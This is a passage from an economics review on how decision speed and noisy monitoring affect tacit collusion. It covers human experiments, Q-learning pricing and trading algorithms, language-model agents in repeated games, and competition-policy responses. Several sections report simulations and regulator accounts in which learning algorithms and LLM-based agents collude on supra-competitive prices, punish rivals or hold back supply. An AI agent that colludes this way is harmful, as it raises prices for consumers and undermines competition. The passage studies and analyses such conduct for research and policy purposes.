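According to the theory, fast players fail to cooperate because they punish too often on weak evidence. Among participants who could not chat, this cannot be the main reason for the low cooperation, because most pairs never began to cooperate. Between two thirds and three quarters of participants chose the high output in the first round, before they had seen any prices. They did so even when they decided every second round and collusion was an equilibrium. Noise may also have made it harder to learn. Bigoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth in which noisy monitoring considerably reduced people's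 ability to learn to cooperate in repeated games.

The few players who cooperated behaved much as the theory assumes. They tended to stop cooperating after a low price, and once they had switched to the high output, they did not resume cooperating after a high price.

The chats are better evidence that participants understood the danger of false positives. Two students classified all 504 chats without knowing which treatment each came from. Pairs discussed being lenient after a low price in 19% of chats when they decided every round, 10% when they decided every second round and 5% when they decided every third round. Threats were also about twice as common when pairs decided every round. One participant reassured a partner by writing "if you get a loss its the shock not me".

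Pairs that discussed leniency cooperated for longer if they decided every round or every second round, but not if they decided every third round. This fits the theory, since players are less likely to react hastily to noise when they see three prices before each decision. Discussing leniency may not have prolonged cooperation, however, because pairs who were already more committed to cooperating may have been more likely to discuss it.

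But the participants who could talk cooperated far more than fear of punishment can explain. Cheating lowers the expected price by one unit. Among cooperating participants who decided every second round, an average price one unit lower reduced the probability of choosing the low output again by only about 3 percentage points. Even if that reaction ended cooperation for good, a cheater would gain 0.36, in the units used earlier for this duopoly, and expect to lose at most about 0.05, so a participant who cared only about money should have cheated.

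Promises probably accounted for much of the cooperation. Participants made them in about a third of chats, and those pairs cooperated for longer at every speed. Some people may dislike breaking their word, and such motives could easily outweigh the differences in incentives between the three treatments, which are very small in theory. Bigoni and colleagues concede that incentives may have varied too little to produce strong effects. Treatments that differed more in speed would provide a better test, but they would also differ more in the chance that a game continues after each decision.

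### Predictions that still need a test

These experiments leave much of the theory about information untested. Bigoni and colleagues varied how often participants could act but always showed them every price. They suggest fixing the speed of decisions and varying how often information arrives, to test whether delayed reports help as Pearce and colleagues predicted. They also propose replacing the noisy price with separate events. Fast play should then do more harm when the events are good news than when they are bad news.

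Results with more than two firms, or with communication during the game, would be useful for policy. Some jurisdictions already restrict how and when petrol stations can change their prices, as Tam (2023) notes in a thesis on pricing frequency and tacit collusion. The Tilburg results suggest that such rules may matter less than whether firms can talk to each other. Bigoni and colleagues see these results as support for the authorities' focus on cartels whose members communicate.

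## Experiments with pricing, trading and language-model agents

Unlike the Tilburg participants, pricing algorithms in a simulation cannot make each other promises, so any cooperation between them must have another source. Some learn to punish, much as the theory assumes, while others earn collusive profits without ever reacting to what a rival does.

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates, one for the long-run profit from each action in each situation, or state. After every period it updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

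new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the new state)

The learning rate w is the weight on the latest experience. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes it explores by choosing at random. It has no model of the market and no information about how its rival works.

### Learning to fight price wars

*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) places two Q-learners in a version of Green and Porter's market. The price is a demand level minus total output, and demand is either 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each algorithm chooses among 15 outputs between 70 and 105, and sees only the previous period's price. On average, each firm would earn 10,000 by supplying 100 units without an agreement, and 11,250 by supplying 75 under full collusion. The discount factor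 is 0.95.

The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. They measured collusion by the profit gain, which is 0% at the Cournot profit and 100% under full collusion.

| What the algorithms see | Constant demand | Demand of 290 or 310 | Five demand levels from 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' past outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
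| Only the past price | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

Fluctuating demand can affect learning even when the algorithms see each other's outputs, so the effect of imperfect monitoring is the extra fall in the second row. It is about 9 percentage points with small demand shocks and about 18 with large ones.

The algorithms had learned to punish. When the researchers forced one of them to overproduce for a period, the other raised its output and then gradually returned to its earlier level. The algorithms also fought price wars after bad demand shocks, even though neither had deviated. Since they remembered only one price, they could not count the periods of a price war as Green and Porter's firms do. But on average, they learned to respond to a low price with an output increase too small to keep the price down. The price therefore recovered a little each period, which made the next response milder,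 until the price war ended.

This is good evidence that simple learners can discover punishment, but it is a weak test of whether noise prevents it. If both firms are supposed to supply 75 units, the price can only be 140 or 160. If one firm supplies 77.5 instead, the price is 137.5 or 157.5, neither of which can occur when both comply. The only deviation that can be mistaken for weak demand is an increase of exactly 20 units, and only when demand is high. The wider shocks have the same weakness, because their levels are 25 units apart. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's market, by contrast, any price can occur whether or not a firm has cheated.

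Adding firms made collusion only slightly harder. The profit gain was 72.7% with three firms and 66.6% with four. Remembering three past prices instead of one lowered the gain in the duopoly to 64.5%, although a longer record contains better evidence. Calzolari and colleagues suspect that the larger table needed for a longer memory was harder to learn.

Demand shocks that both algorithms can see do not weaken monitoring in this way. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learners still colluded, and they lowered their prices when demand was strong, which is when high prices were hardest to sustain.

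### Traders that collude without punishing

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) varied noise over a much wider range. Their Q-learners are speculators that are given an asset's end-of-period value before they trade. The more aggressively they trade, the closer the price moves to that value and the less profit each of them makes, so they would earn more together by trading cautiously. Other traders place random orders, which also move the price, so a speculator cannot work out exactly what its rival did from the price.

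The main experiments used two speculators and a discount factor of 0.95. The standard deviation of the random orders ranged from about 0.007 to 148. Profits were above the competitive level across this range and were highest when the noise was very low or very high.

At a standard deviation of 0.1, the profit gain was about 75%, and it depended on punishment. The researchers tested this by adding an artificial shock to the random orders. The speculators ignored a shock equal to 0.25% of their usual order, but responded to shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% with similar bursts of aggressive trading that lasted about two periods. When the researchers removed the past price from the algorithms' inputs, the profit gain fell to zero.

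When the noise had a standard deviation of 100, the speculators did not react to such shocks or to a rival that the researchers forced to trade aggressively. They still earned about 54 each, the same as with low noise.

Dou and colleagues trace these profits to a bias in learning. If an aggressive trade coincides with unlucky random orders, the algorithm loses heavily, lowers its estimate of that trade's value and avoids it afterwards. It therefore seldom corrects an estimate that is too low. After a lucky trade, the algorithm repeats the trade and soon corrects an estimate that is too high. Random orders affect large trades more than small ones, so the algorithms abandon aggressive trading too readily. Both profit as a result, although either one could earn more by trading aggressively.

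Patience also affects the two mechanisms differently. Raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 increased collusion when noise was low, as expected if the threat of punishment sustains collusion, but had little effect when noise was high.

Price-triggered punishment dominated when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 3, and the learning bias dominated when it was above about 20. The learning bias also dominated at every noise level when the market contained few investors who ignore news about the asset's value. In such a market, speculators have to trade cautiously to keep their information out of the price, so the price contains little evidence of how they behaved.

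Dou and colleagues compare their high-noise market to those of Pearce and colleagues and of Sannikov and Skrzypacz, where noise prevents price triggers from sustaining collusion. But they varied noise and patience separately and did not vary the time between trades, which would change both at once. They chose a discount factor of 0.95 to represent high-frequency trading.

### Price experiments that move together

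*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), many firms estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales, often without modelling their competitors, and then charge the price that looks most profitable.

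Such methods can raise prices without punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) simulated sellers whose algorithms try out different prices and ignore competitors' prices. Prices settled at the competitive level when the noise in sales data was large relative to the effect of the price changes, but rose above it when the noise was small and could reach the level that maximises joint profit.

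The reason is that a seller can mistake its rival's price changes for features of its own demand. Suppose that, apart from noise, each seller's sales are

1 − 2 × own price + rival's price

and that production costs nothing. The competitive price is 1/3 and the joint-profit price is 1/2. If the sellers experiment independently, each correctly finds that raising its price by one unit costs two units of sales. But if the rival's price tends to rise by c whenever its own price rises by one, the seller measures a loss of only 2 − c. It then believes that customers are less sensitive to price than they are. When both sellers make this mistake, the price settles at

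p = 1/(3 − c)

This is 0.33 for independent experiments, 0.4 if c is one half, and 0.5 if the two prices move together. The algorithms' experiments can become correlated when the data are clear, but noise breaks the correlation.

More noise therefore lowered prices in this simulation, as it did among the Q-learners in Green and Porter's market, but for a different reason. If noise reduces collusion, that does not prove that punishment had sustained it. *Too Noisy to Collude?* (Zhang, 2025) proposes that regulators give pricing algorithms less accurate data so that they cannot collude, but noise does not always reduce collusion. Among Dou and colleagues' traders, a moderate amount of noise would weaken collusion, but a large amount would restore the profits through the learning bias.

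### When one seller is faster than the other

A difference in speed can raise prices even if sellers understand the market perfectly and never punish each other. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected more than three million hourly price observations for seven brands of allergy medicine from five large online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but the intervals differed, and the faster retailers appeared to use automated rules that respond to rivals' prices. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives once a day and once an hour as typical schedules.

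Brown and MacKay modelled such markets by assuming that firms respond only to current conditions, so they cannot punish past behaviour. Prices can still be higher than if all firms set them at the same time. The demand curve from the previous example shows why. Suppose one seller changes its price once a week and the other once an hour. If the slow seller charges s, the fast one soon responds with its most profitable price, (1 + s)/4. The slow seller knows that its rival will follow any price increase with one a quarter as large, so it loses fewer customers than if the rival's price were fixed.

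| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| One can respond quickly | 0.357 | 0.339 | 0.223 | 0.230 |

Both sellers' prices and profits rise. The fast seller undercuts the slow one and gains more, but the slow seller also earns slightly more than it would if it matched its rival's speed. These increases come from the difference in speed, not from either seller giving up a short-run gain to avoid a price war. In this example, they would disappear if both sellers became equally fast and chose their prices simultaneously.

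This makes field data harder to interpret. In a study of German petrol stations cited by Calzolari and colleagues, Assad and co-authors found that the adoption of pricing algorithms was associated with a sizeable increase in margins. Learned punishment could produce such an increase, but so could quick responses to slower rivals or correlated price experiments.

### Learning rates and update times

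Firms can also choose how fast their algorithms learn, which is different from how often the algorithms act. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyses two sellers in a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller's algorithm continually adjusts its probability of charging a high price in whichever direction raises current profit. It has no memory and cannot punish, and both algorithms always end up charging the low price. The sellers choose the learning rates beforehand and care about the profits they earn while the algorithms learn.

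In one example, two sellers each earn 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other earns −3. Charging the low price therefore earns a seller 1 more when its rival's price is high and 2 more when its rival's price is low, so each algorithm cuts its price faster once the other has cut its own. A seller with a very fast algorithm soon pushes its rival to the low price as well. If both begin by charging the high price 90% of the time and the rival's learning rate is 1, a seller's most profitable learning rate is about 0.91.

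If undercutting gains at least as much against a high-price rival as against a low-price one, faster learning is always better, so the sellers would choose the highest rate available. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved these results instead of simulating them. They conclude that regulators cannot rule out long periods of high prices just because an algorithm is simple and eventually becomes competitive.

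The timing of updates also matters. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two Q-learning sellers change their prices at random times. Whenever one seller updates, the other updates at the same moment with probability q, so they update independently at q = 0 and always together at q = 1.

The researchers compared algorithms with three levels of information about their rival's prices. Algorithms that saw no rival prices, or saw the rival's average price since their own last update, colluded only when updates were well synchronised (high q). Algorithms that saw the rival's current price colluded at every level of synchrony. To check for punishment, the researchers forced price cuts and compared how trained and untrained algorithms responded. Among algorithms that could see prices, patterns of punishment became more common as q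 increased.

Algorithms without such information cannot punish, but two of them may still happen to charge high prices at the same time, find this profitable and repeat it. If they update at different times, they are less likely to find a pair of prices that is profitable for both.

Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that adding random delays to price updates could make collusion harder. They point to Western Australia, where since 2001 petrol stations have had to change their prices at the same time, once a day. Most studies they cite found that prices rose. Germany made petrol prices public without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition increased. But the Australian rule affected how often stations could change their prices, how visible the changes were and how synchronised they were, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

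Their simulation does not isolate the effect of speed either. As q rises from 0 to 1, each seller also updates twice as often. The algorithms learn from the average profit since their last update, and discount the future by the same factor at every update, however much time has passed. Speeding up all the updates would therefore not change what the algorithms learn, except through its effect on the rate at which exploration declines.

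### Why learning differs from equilibrium play

In the theory, the discount factor follows from the interest rate and the period length, but for a Q-learner it is a training setting. If a firm switches its algorithm from daily to hourly decisions but leaves δ at 0.95, the algorithm discounts the future by 5% an hour instead of 5% a day. Δ has fallen, but r has risen by the same factor, so rΔ is unchanged. The algorithm therefore gets none of the benefit that speed brings under perfect monitoring. To keep the original daily discount rate, it would need a discount factor of about 0.998 an hour.

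Faster interaction also gives algorithms more opportunities to learn in a given time. The algorithms in Green and Porter's market took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. 500,000 periods last 57 years at one decision an hour, but less than six days at one a second. Greater speed could therefore lead to collusion in practice by giving the algorithms time to learn it, even if speed reduces how much collusion an equilibrium can support.

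Some algorithms would still take too long to learn during live trading. Dou and colleagues' trading algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods, or about eight months to 1,600 years at one trade a second. Firms often train such algorithms in simulated markets first, but what the algorithms learn may depend on their training partner. When Calzolari and colleagues matched trained algorithms with new partners and switched off exploration, the profit gain fell from about 75% to 40%. It recovered to more than 60% within a few thousand periods.

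Exploration also adds noise, because a rival that sees only the price cannot distinguish a random choice from cheating or weak demand. After 500,000 periods, each of Calzolari and colleagues' algorithms was still choosing at random 13.5% of the time, so at least one did so in about a quarter of periods. By two million periods, exploration had almost stopped. In a changing market, however, an algorithm that stops exploring loses the ability to adapt, and the 2025 survey cites a study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude at all.

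Shorter periods also make each lesson less reliable. If the noise in average profit over a period has standard deviation σ/√Δ, the noise in a Q-learner's estimate is roughly

σ√(w/(2Δ))

when the learning rate w is small. If the period becomes 100 times shorter and w stays the same, the estimates become ten times as noisy. They stay equally precise only if w shrinks in proportion to Δ, so that the algorithm averages over the same amount of real time. A badly adjusted learning rate could therefore make collusion disappear, or appear through the learning bias, for reasons unrelated to incentives.

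Learning algorithms could also collude better than equilibrium players if they see less information. Firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's market cannot sustain collusion by pooling a month's prices, because each would use the early prices to judge when it could safely cheat. An algorithm that sees only the previous month's average price cannot time its cheating this way, so it may keep to an arrangement that a better-informed firm would exploit. If its rival later switches to an algorithm that tracks daily prices, the arrangement could collapse. In Dou and colleagues' low-noise market, however, giving all the traders longer price histories strengthened collusion.

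### Language-model agents

Large language models are trained on text that covers games and strategies, so agents built on them do not need millions of rounds to learn to retaliate. Researchers usually describe the rules in a prompt and have the model choose a move each round.

A longer expected future may not be what makes cooperation worthwhile for these agents. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, varied the probability that a game continues, which acts like a discount factor. This did not change how much the agents cooperated in repeated games, as Fontana and colleagues had found earlier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Agents that could propose contracts to each other did better, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get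 everyone to cooperate.

Dou and colleagues' traders were similarly insensitive to the discount factor when noise was high, and they were not using punishment. Such insensitivity is weaker evidence that a language model is not using punishment. A model might retaliate against defection because such strategies are common in its training text, without calculating whether the expected length of the game makes the threat effective.

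*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) added noise to the repeated prisoner's dilemma to represent mistakes in carrying out an action, much like the Harvard experiment, in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. This design tests whether agents forgive accidents. It does not test the problem that speed creates in the theory, because each observation is equally informative however often the agents act.

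The results may also depend on how researchers present the game. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a test with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers keep the payoffs fixed but vary the agents' personas, the wording of the instructions and the format in which agents see past rounds. They run each version 30 times, against fixed strategies and between two identical agents. If cooperation changes with the wording, comparing fast and slow agents with only one prompt could easily mislead.

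### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment with learning algorithms or language models appears to vary the period length while holding the amount of information per unit of time fixed. The duopoly in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example would be a good test case, because the theory predicts a large effect there. At its interest rate of 10% a year, the settings for each speed would be as follows.

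| Period length | Discount factor | Standard deviation of average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.905 | 0.03 |
| 1 month | 0.992 | 0.10 |
| 1 day | 0.9997 | 0.57 |

Researchers would train pairs of algorithms at each speed, changing the discount factor and the noise together as in the table. They would also train two comparison groups. In one, the algorithms would see each other's outputs exactly. In the other, the standard deviation of the noise would stay at 0.03 per period at every speed, so faster algorithms would receive more information per year. If the theory describes what the algorithms learn, profits should collapse at high speed only in the main group, where the amount of information per year is fixed.

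The researchers would also need to test two versions of the learning settings. One would keep the learning rate and exploration schedule fixed per decision, as a firm might if it ran its existing software more often. The other would adjust them to real time. The researchers would record profits after equal numbers of decisions and after equal amounts of market time, to separate the profits the algorithms can sustain from how soon they reach them.

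High profits at daily speed would not by themselves refute the theory, because they might come from a learning bias. To check for this, the researchers would have to force one algorithm to overproduce, add artificial price shocks, and hide past prices, as Dou and colleagues did. They could also train a new algorithm against each finished one to see whether it could profit by cheating. If it could, the original pair had missed a profitable deviation, and their high profits did not come from an equilibrium.

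The experiment could then replace the noisy price with good-news or bad-news events, as Bigoni and colleagues proposed for human players. Language-model agents could play the same games without the long training, but the researchers would need to repeat each condition with several wordings and tell the agents how much real time passed between decisions.

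## Applying the results to agents that act at machine speed

A software agent can change a price, accept an offer or send a job to a server many times a minute. How this speed affects cooperation depends on what else speeds up along with the agent's actions.

### Four clocks

Machine speed can change how often agents act, how often they look at the evidence, how fast informative evidence accumulates, and how soon after an event the evidence arrives. An upgrade may speed up only some of these. Suppose an online shop with a hundred sales a day lets its pricing agent decide every second instead of every hour. The agent acts 3,600 times as often, but customers don't buy any faster, so a rival that watches its own sales for signs of undercutting learns no more in a day than before.

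The table gives the usual effect on cooperation of speeding up one clock while the others stay the same.

| Clock | If evidence is exact | If evidence is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| How often agents act | Helps | Can destroy cooperation that relies on collective punishment |
| How often agents look | Helps, because cheating comes to light sooner | Adds nothing while actions are fixed, but otherwise shows agents when cheating is safe |
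| How fast evidence accumulates | Makes no difference | Helps |
| How soon evidence is reported | Helps | Can hurt, because agents can no longer judge a long stretch of conduct at once |

The first row contrasts the trigger strategies of perfect monitoring with the theorems of Pearce and colleagues and of Sannikov and Skrzypacz. The second row draws on Fudenberg and Levine's comparison of players who watch a signal's whole path with players who see only its total. Sugaya and Wolitzky's inequality applies to the third clock because it compares the information that arrives per year with the interest rate. The delayed reports in Pearce and colleagues' work concern the fourth clock.

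If all four clocks run a hundred times faster, the agents play the same game in a hundredth of the time. This has the same effect as dividing the interest rate by a hundred, which makes the agents more patient, and greater patience does no harm in any of these models. Problems arise when agents act faster but evidence still accumulates at its old pace.

### Two agents sharing a computing service

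Suppose two companies' agents send jobs to a computing service with limited capacity. Each agent can keep to an agreed number of requests or send more, which slows the other's jobs. The numbers in this hypothetical example are inferred from the formulas in earlier sections, not taken from a published study.

With the familiar payoffs, each company gets 1 if both agents show restraint and 0 if neither does, and an agent that overuses the service while the other shows restraint gains an extra 0.5. The interest rate is 10% a year. An agent can punish overuse only by abandoning restraint itself, which hurts both companies. The next table shows the highest payoff that symmetric restraint can give each company under three kinds of evidence.

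| Evidence | Hourly decisions | Decisions every minute | Decisions every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log of each agent's requests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occasional outage reports | 0.975 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Noisy reading of total load | 0.997 | 0.475 | 0 |

With a complete log, faster decisions help cooperation, but the gain would hardly matter to the companies. Agents that decide hourly can already resist a temptation about 87,600 times as large as the payoff from restraint, and deciding every second raises this to about 315 million times. Whether the log is complete matters more to the companies, since an agent could send extra jobs through another account.

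For the outage reports, suppose the service fails six times a year when both agents show restraint and thirty times a year when one overuses it. Agents that decide hourly can ignore nearly all single outages and threaten to end restraint only after two in the same hour, which are 25 times as likely when one agent overuses the service. Agents that decide every second almost never see two outages in one period. They must respond to single outages, which are only five times as likely with overuse, for example by answering each one with about nine days of unrestrained use. Faster decisions therefore reduce the benefit of restraint, but most of it remains.

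Good news would be much less useful. Suppose the service instead announced moments of spare capacity, thirty times a year under restraint and six times a year when one agent overuses the service. Agents that decide more often than about every six days could not then sustain restraint, so even hourly decisions would be far too frequent.

Faster decisions harm restraint most when the agents see only a noisy reading of total load. Assume that an hour of overuse by one agent raises that hour's average load by one standard deviation. Agents that decide hourly can punish readings about 5.4 standard deviations above normal, which are 160 times as likely with overuse as without it. The average over a second is 60 times as noisy, so a second of overuse raises it by only a sixtieth of a standard deviation. Even with the strictest cut-off that still deters overuse, readings above it are then only about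 1.1 times as likely with overuse as without it. Restraint requires a ratio above 1.5, and in this example it fails once agents decide more often than about every half minute.

The service has two ways to fix this. It could measure each company's load separately, even if the measurements are noisy, and move credits from the company that used more than expected to the one that used less. These transfers deter overuse however fast the agents act. Or it could let each agent change its request rate only once an hour. The agents could not easily agree to this limit, because each would gain from secretly reacting faster, but the service can enforce it.

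### Does speed favour collusion?

If the two agents belonged to sellers who were holding back supply, customers would want restraint to fail. The OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion*, a background paper from 2017, argues that fast, transparent markets make this less likely. An annex to the paper contains a proof. Let T be the time firms take to detect a deviation and L the time they take to respond. In the notation used here, with competitive profit set to 0, collusion is an equilibrium if

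π ≥ (π + g)(1 − e^(−r(T + L)))

This is the earlier condition for cooperation under perfect monitoring, with T + L replacing the period length, so firms can sustain collusion if both lags are short enough.

In this proof, T measures how long firms take to learn of a deviation, not how sure they are that it happened. The result covers how often firms act and observe, and how soon they receive reports, but not how fast informative evidence accumulates. *Algorithms and Collusion* calls its assumptions strong and says that perfect transparency and instant retaliation may be hard to find in practice.

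The paper also argues that algorithms with good data can tell a deliberate price cut from a reaction to market conditions or a mistake, and so avoid unnecessary retaliation. Better data would help firms collude at higher speeds. In the duopoly where firms watch a market price, halving the noise lets them act four times as often with equally precise evidence in each period. But the impossibility theorem holds for any amount of Brownian noise above zero, so collusion still fails if firms act often enough.

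Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices high without an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Problems and Counter-Measures*, Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) expect software that matches discounts within seconds to extend tacit collusion from markets with two sellers to markets with perhaps five or six. They limit this claim to concentrated markets with similar products, where algorithms can monitor prices and other key terms well enough.

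The noisy-monitoring theorems are consistent with this claim, but they show that it cannot be extended to markets where monitoring is poor. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many markets have good monitoring. Sellers can observe rivals' posted prices on a website or at a petrol station almost exactly, but not their private discounts, negotiated contracts or offers tailored to one customer. Pricing software can produce such offers too, so it may make rivals' prices harder to observe while letting sellers react to them faster.

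Price wars could help to distinguish collusion with exact evidence from collusion with noisy evidence. *Algorithms and Collusion* predicts that price wars between colluding algorithms will almost never occur, except through errors, because no firm has a reason to deviate. It quotes an account of one such error, in which malfunctioning software cut the price of large televisions from thousands to pennies. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, colluding firms fight price wars regularly although nobody has cheated. Steady high prices would therefore fit collusion with exact evidence, and repeated collapses and recoveries would fit collusion with noisy evidence. Neither pattern would prove collusion, since costs and demand also affect prices.

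### What competition authorities say now

Authorities have become more concerned about agents but have not settled this question. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018), which covers a 2017 discussion, found that digitalisation was changing the conditions for collusion but that "the direction and magnitude of the effect is still not clear". In *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets*, a note for the OECD, Thiemann (2025) still listed the implications of agentic AI among the areas for future research.

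In its March 2026 post *AI and collusion*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepts that agents could learn to coordinate prices without being told to. It cites experiments by Fish and co-authors in which agents based on language models settled on prices above the competitive level, and work by Keppo and co-authors, who found that a larger and more varied group of agents can reduce the risk. It sees "no overall consensus" among researchers. The CMA mentions speed mostly as a benefit, because it lets businesses adjust prices in real time, but warns that a common algorithm makes real-time coordination easier. The post does not distinguish markets where agents see each other's conduct exactly from those where they must infer it.

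*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes agents that plan tasks and coordinate with other agents with some autonomy, although agents that shop for consumers were not yet available in France. trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Natalie Harsdorf, the head of Austria's competition authority, warned that new technology brings new dangers for competition and said that price-fixing by AI agents or algorithms was already an issue in the United States. Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* (2026) reports that the European Commission has several investigations into algorithmic pricing under way.

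The authorities' rules on sharing information may matter more here than their views on speed. When evidence is noisy, colluding firms need data on individual rivals or an intermediary that can keep secrets, as in the lysine cartel and Rahman's mediated schemes. A pricing service that collects confidential data from several competitors could supply both. The CMA warns that passing sensitive information through such a hub can be illegal, and now offers leniency to firms that report it. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) notes that permissive rules can facilitate tacit collusion, but overly strict ones can discourage legitimate collaboration.

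### High-frequency negotiation and unstable markets

Speed also raises other concerns in systems of many AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues expect users to want agents that negotiate at ever higher frequency to get them better deals. They call this high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, and warn that it may benefit some users much more than others.

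Faster negotiation does not necessarily speed up the repeated game between two agents. Each agent sees the other's offers exactly, so it detects a broken promise about the next offer at once. But it may observe only with noise whether the other side later delivers what it agreed to, and making offers faster does not change the evidence about delivery. For example, two agents might exchange a thousand offers in a second and then take a month to find out whether the service purchased is any good.

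Tomašev and colleagues also fear that a crash among agents could spread. They describe the agent economy as a sandbox partly separate from the human economy, and call it permeable if events inside it easily affect the world outside. A sudden crash in an unplanned, permeable sandbox could cause widespread financial harm.

This can happen without anyone breaking an agreement, as in the crash of American financial markets on 6 May 2010, which *Algorithms and Collusion* describes. According to a report by two US regulators, a fund's program was selling futures contracts at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Share indices collapsed, then recovered after an automatic five-second halt in trading, all within 36 minutes. The exact cause is still disputed.

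Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, would class this as a case of destabilising dynamics, in which systems that adapt to each other create dangerous feedback loops. They treat it as one of seven factors that can lead to three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude. A change in speed can therefore prevent one failure and cause another. Fast decisions on noisy evidence might break up a cartel, but they could also lead agents that share a power grid to abandon restraint.

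Competition between companies could also make agents faster than is good for them as a group. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous, adaptive agents to have an advantage over systems that keep humans in the loop. Someone outside the relationship may have to impose a slower pace, as with the colluding firms that each wanted to be faster in secret.

### Slowing agents down on purpose

The most developed proposal of this kind is for financial exchanges. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. When news raises the value of a security, the fastest trader can buy at the old price before the seller withdraws the offer, so traders spend heavily to be slightly faster than each other. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them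 together at a single price. Traders whose orders arrived in the same batch would compete on price, and a tiny advantage in speed would rarely matter.

In a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish and colleagues also wrote that batching should make markets less vulnerable to very short crashes. They argued that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast, whereas batching allows for their limits.

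The proposal is meant to end a race for speed, not to prevent collusion. A longer period could in principle help colluders, because each batch contains more evidence than a single order and nobody can react until it closes. A tenth of a second seems too short for this to matter much, since almost no collusion survives daily decisions in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's duopoly, and a day is 864,000 times as long. But how long a period must be to help colluders depends on how fast evidence accumulates. With the noisy load reading in the computing example, slowing decisions from every second to every minute would raise the payoff from 0 to 0.475. If the two companies were colluding sellers, a rule that slowed them this much would restore nearly half the profit from full collusion.

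The information revealed after an auction may matter more than the auction's length. If everyone could see who submitted each bid, a cartel could identify a member who cheated and punish only that member. Ezrachi and Stucke quote William Kovacic, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who made the same point about public procurement. When officials open sealed bids in public, colluding bidders can check whether the others kept to the agreement. Kovacic therefore suggested that only an overseer inside the purchasing organisation, such as an inspector general, should inspect the bids.

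Batching also makes everyone act at the same time, which would remove the higher prices that Brown and MacKay attributed to a fast seller's ability to respond to a slow one. But in Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations, synchronised updates helped some learning algorithms collude.

Rules that slow price changes in consumer markets have a different rationale, which is that a seller could cut its price and attract customers before its rivals respond. Ezrachi and Stucke discuss petrol stations in Austria and Western Australia, where the rules prevent sellers from matching each other's prices more than once a day. By the formula for exact evidence, though, a day's delay is a weak obstacle to collusion between patient firms. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the threat of a permanent price war deters a seller unless the extra profit from a day of undercutting is more than 3,650 times its daily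 collusive profit. A delay might still work if sellers are impatient or have not worked out how to punish undercutting.

Ezrachi and Stucke also see a danger in a rule that allows immediate price cuts but delays price increases. The rule is intended to protect discounters, but it could help a large firm punish them. If the large firm undercut a discounter, the discounter would be stuck with its low price or have to go lower still. Foreseeing this, the discounter might never cut its price.

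The evidence from petrol markets is also mixed. According to the OECD summary, one expert at the 2017 discussion argued that publishing prices online in real time had enabled petrol stations in Australia, Chile and Germany to raise them. Conjeaud and colleagues, however, report that competition increased in Germany after prices became public.

*Algorithms and Collusion* suggests rules about what algorithms may react to, and the theory favours some of these over others. If algorithms could respond only to the industry's average price, they could not tell which rival had cheated, so targeted punishment would be harder. A ban on reacting to the most recent prices could backfire when evidence is noisy. It would commit firms not to use early prices to decide when to cheat, a commitment they could not make on their own.

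An authority could test a rule before imposing it. Ezrachi and Stucke propose an "algorithmic collusion incubator", in which the authority runs copies of the industry's pricing algorithms and observes, among other things, what happens when price changes slow down. The test would be more informative if the authority varied both how often the algorithms can act and how much information they receive. The copies would also need updating, because the originals may keep learning.

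### Assumptions that may not hold for software

The theorems assume that players choose their best strategies in equilibrium. The experiments on pricing agents already gave reasons to doubt that learning algorithms do this. Other assumptions may also fail because the players are software, and some of these failures would make cooperation easier.

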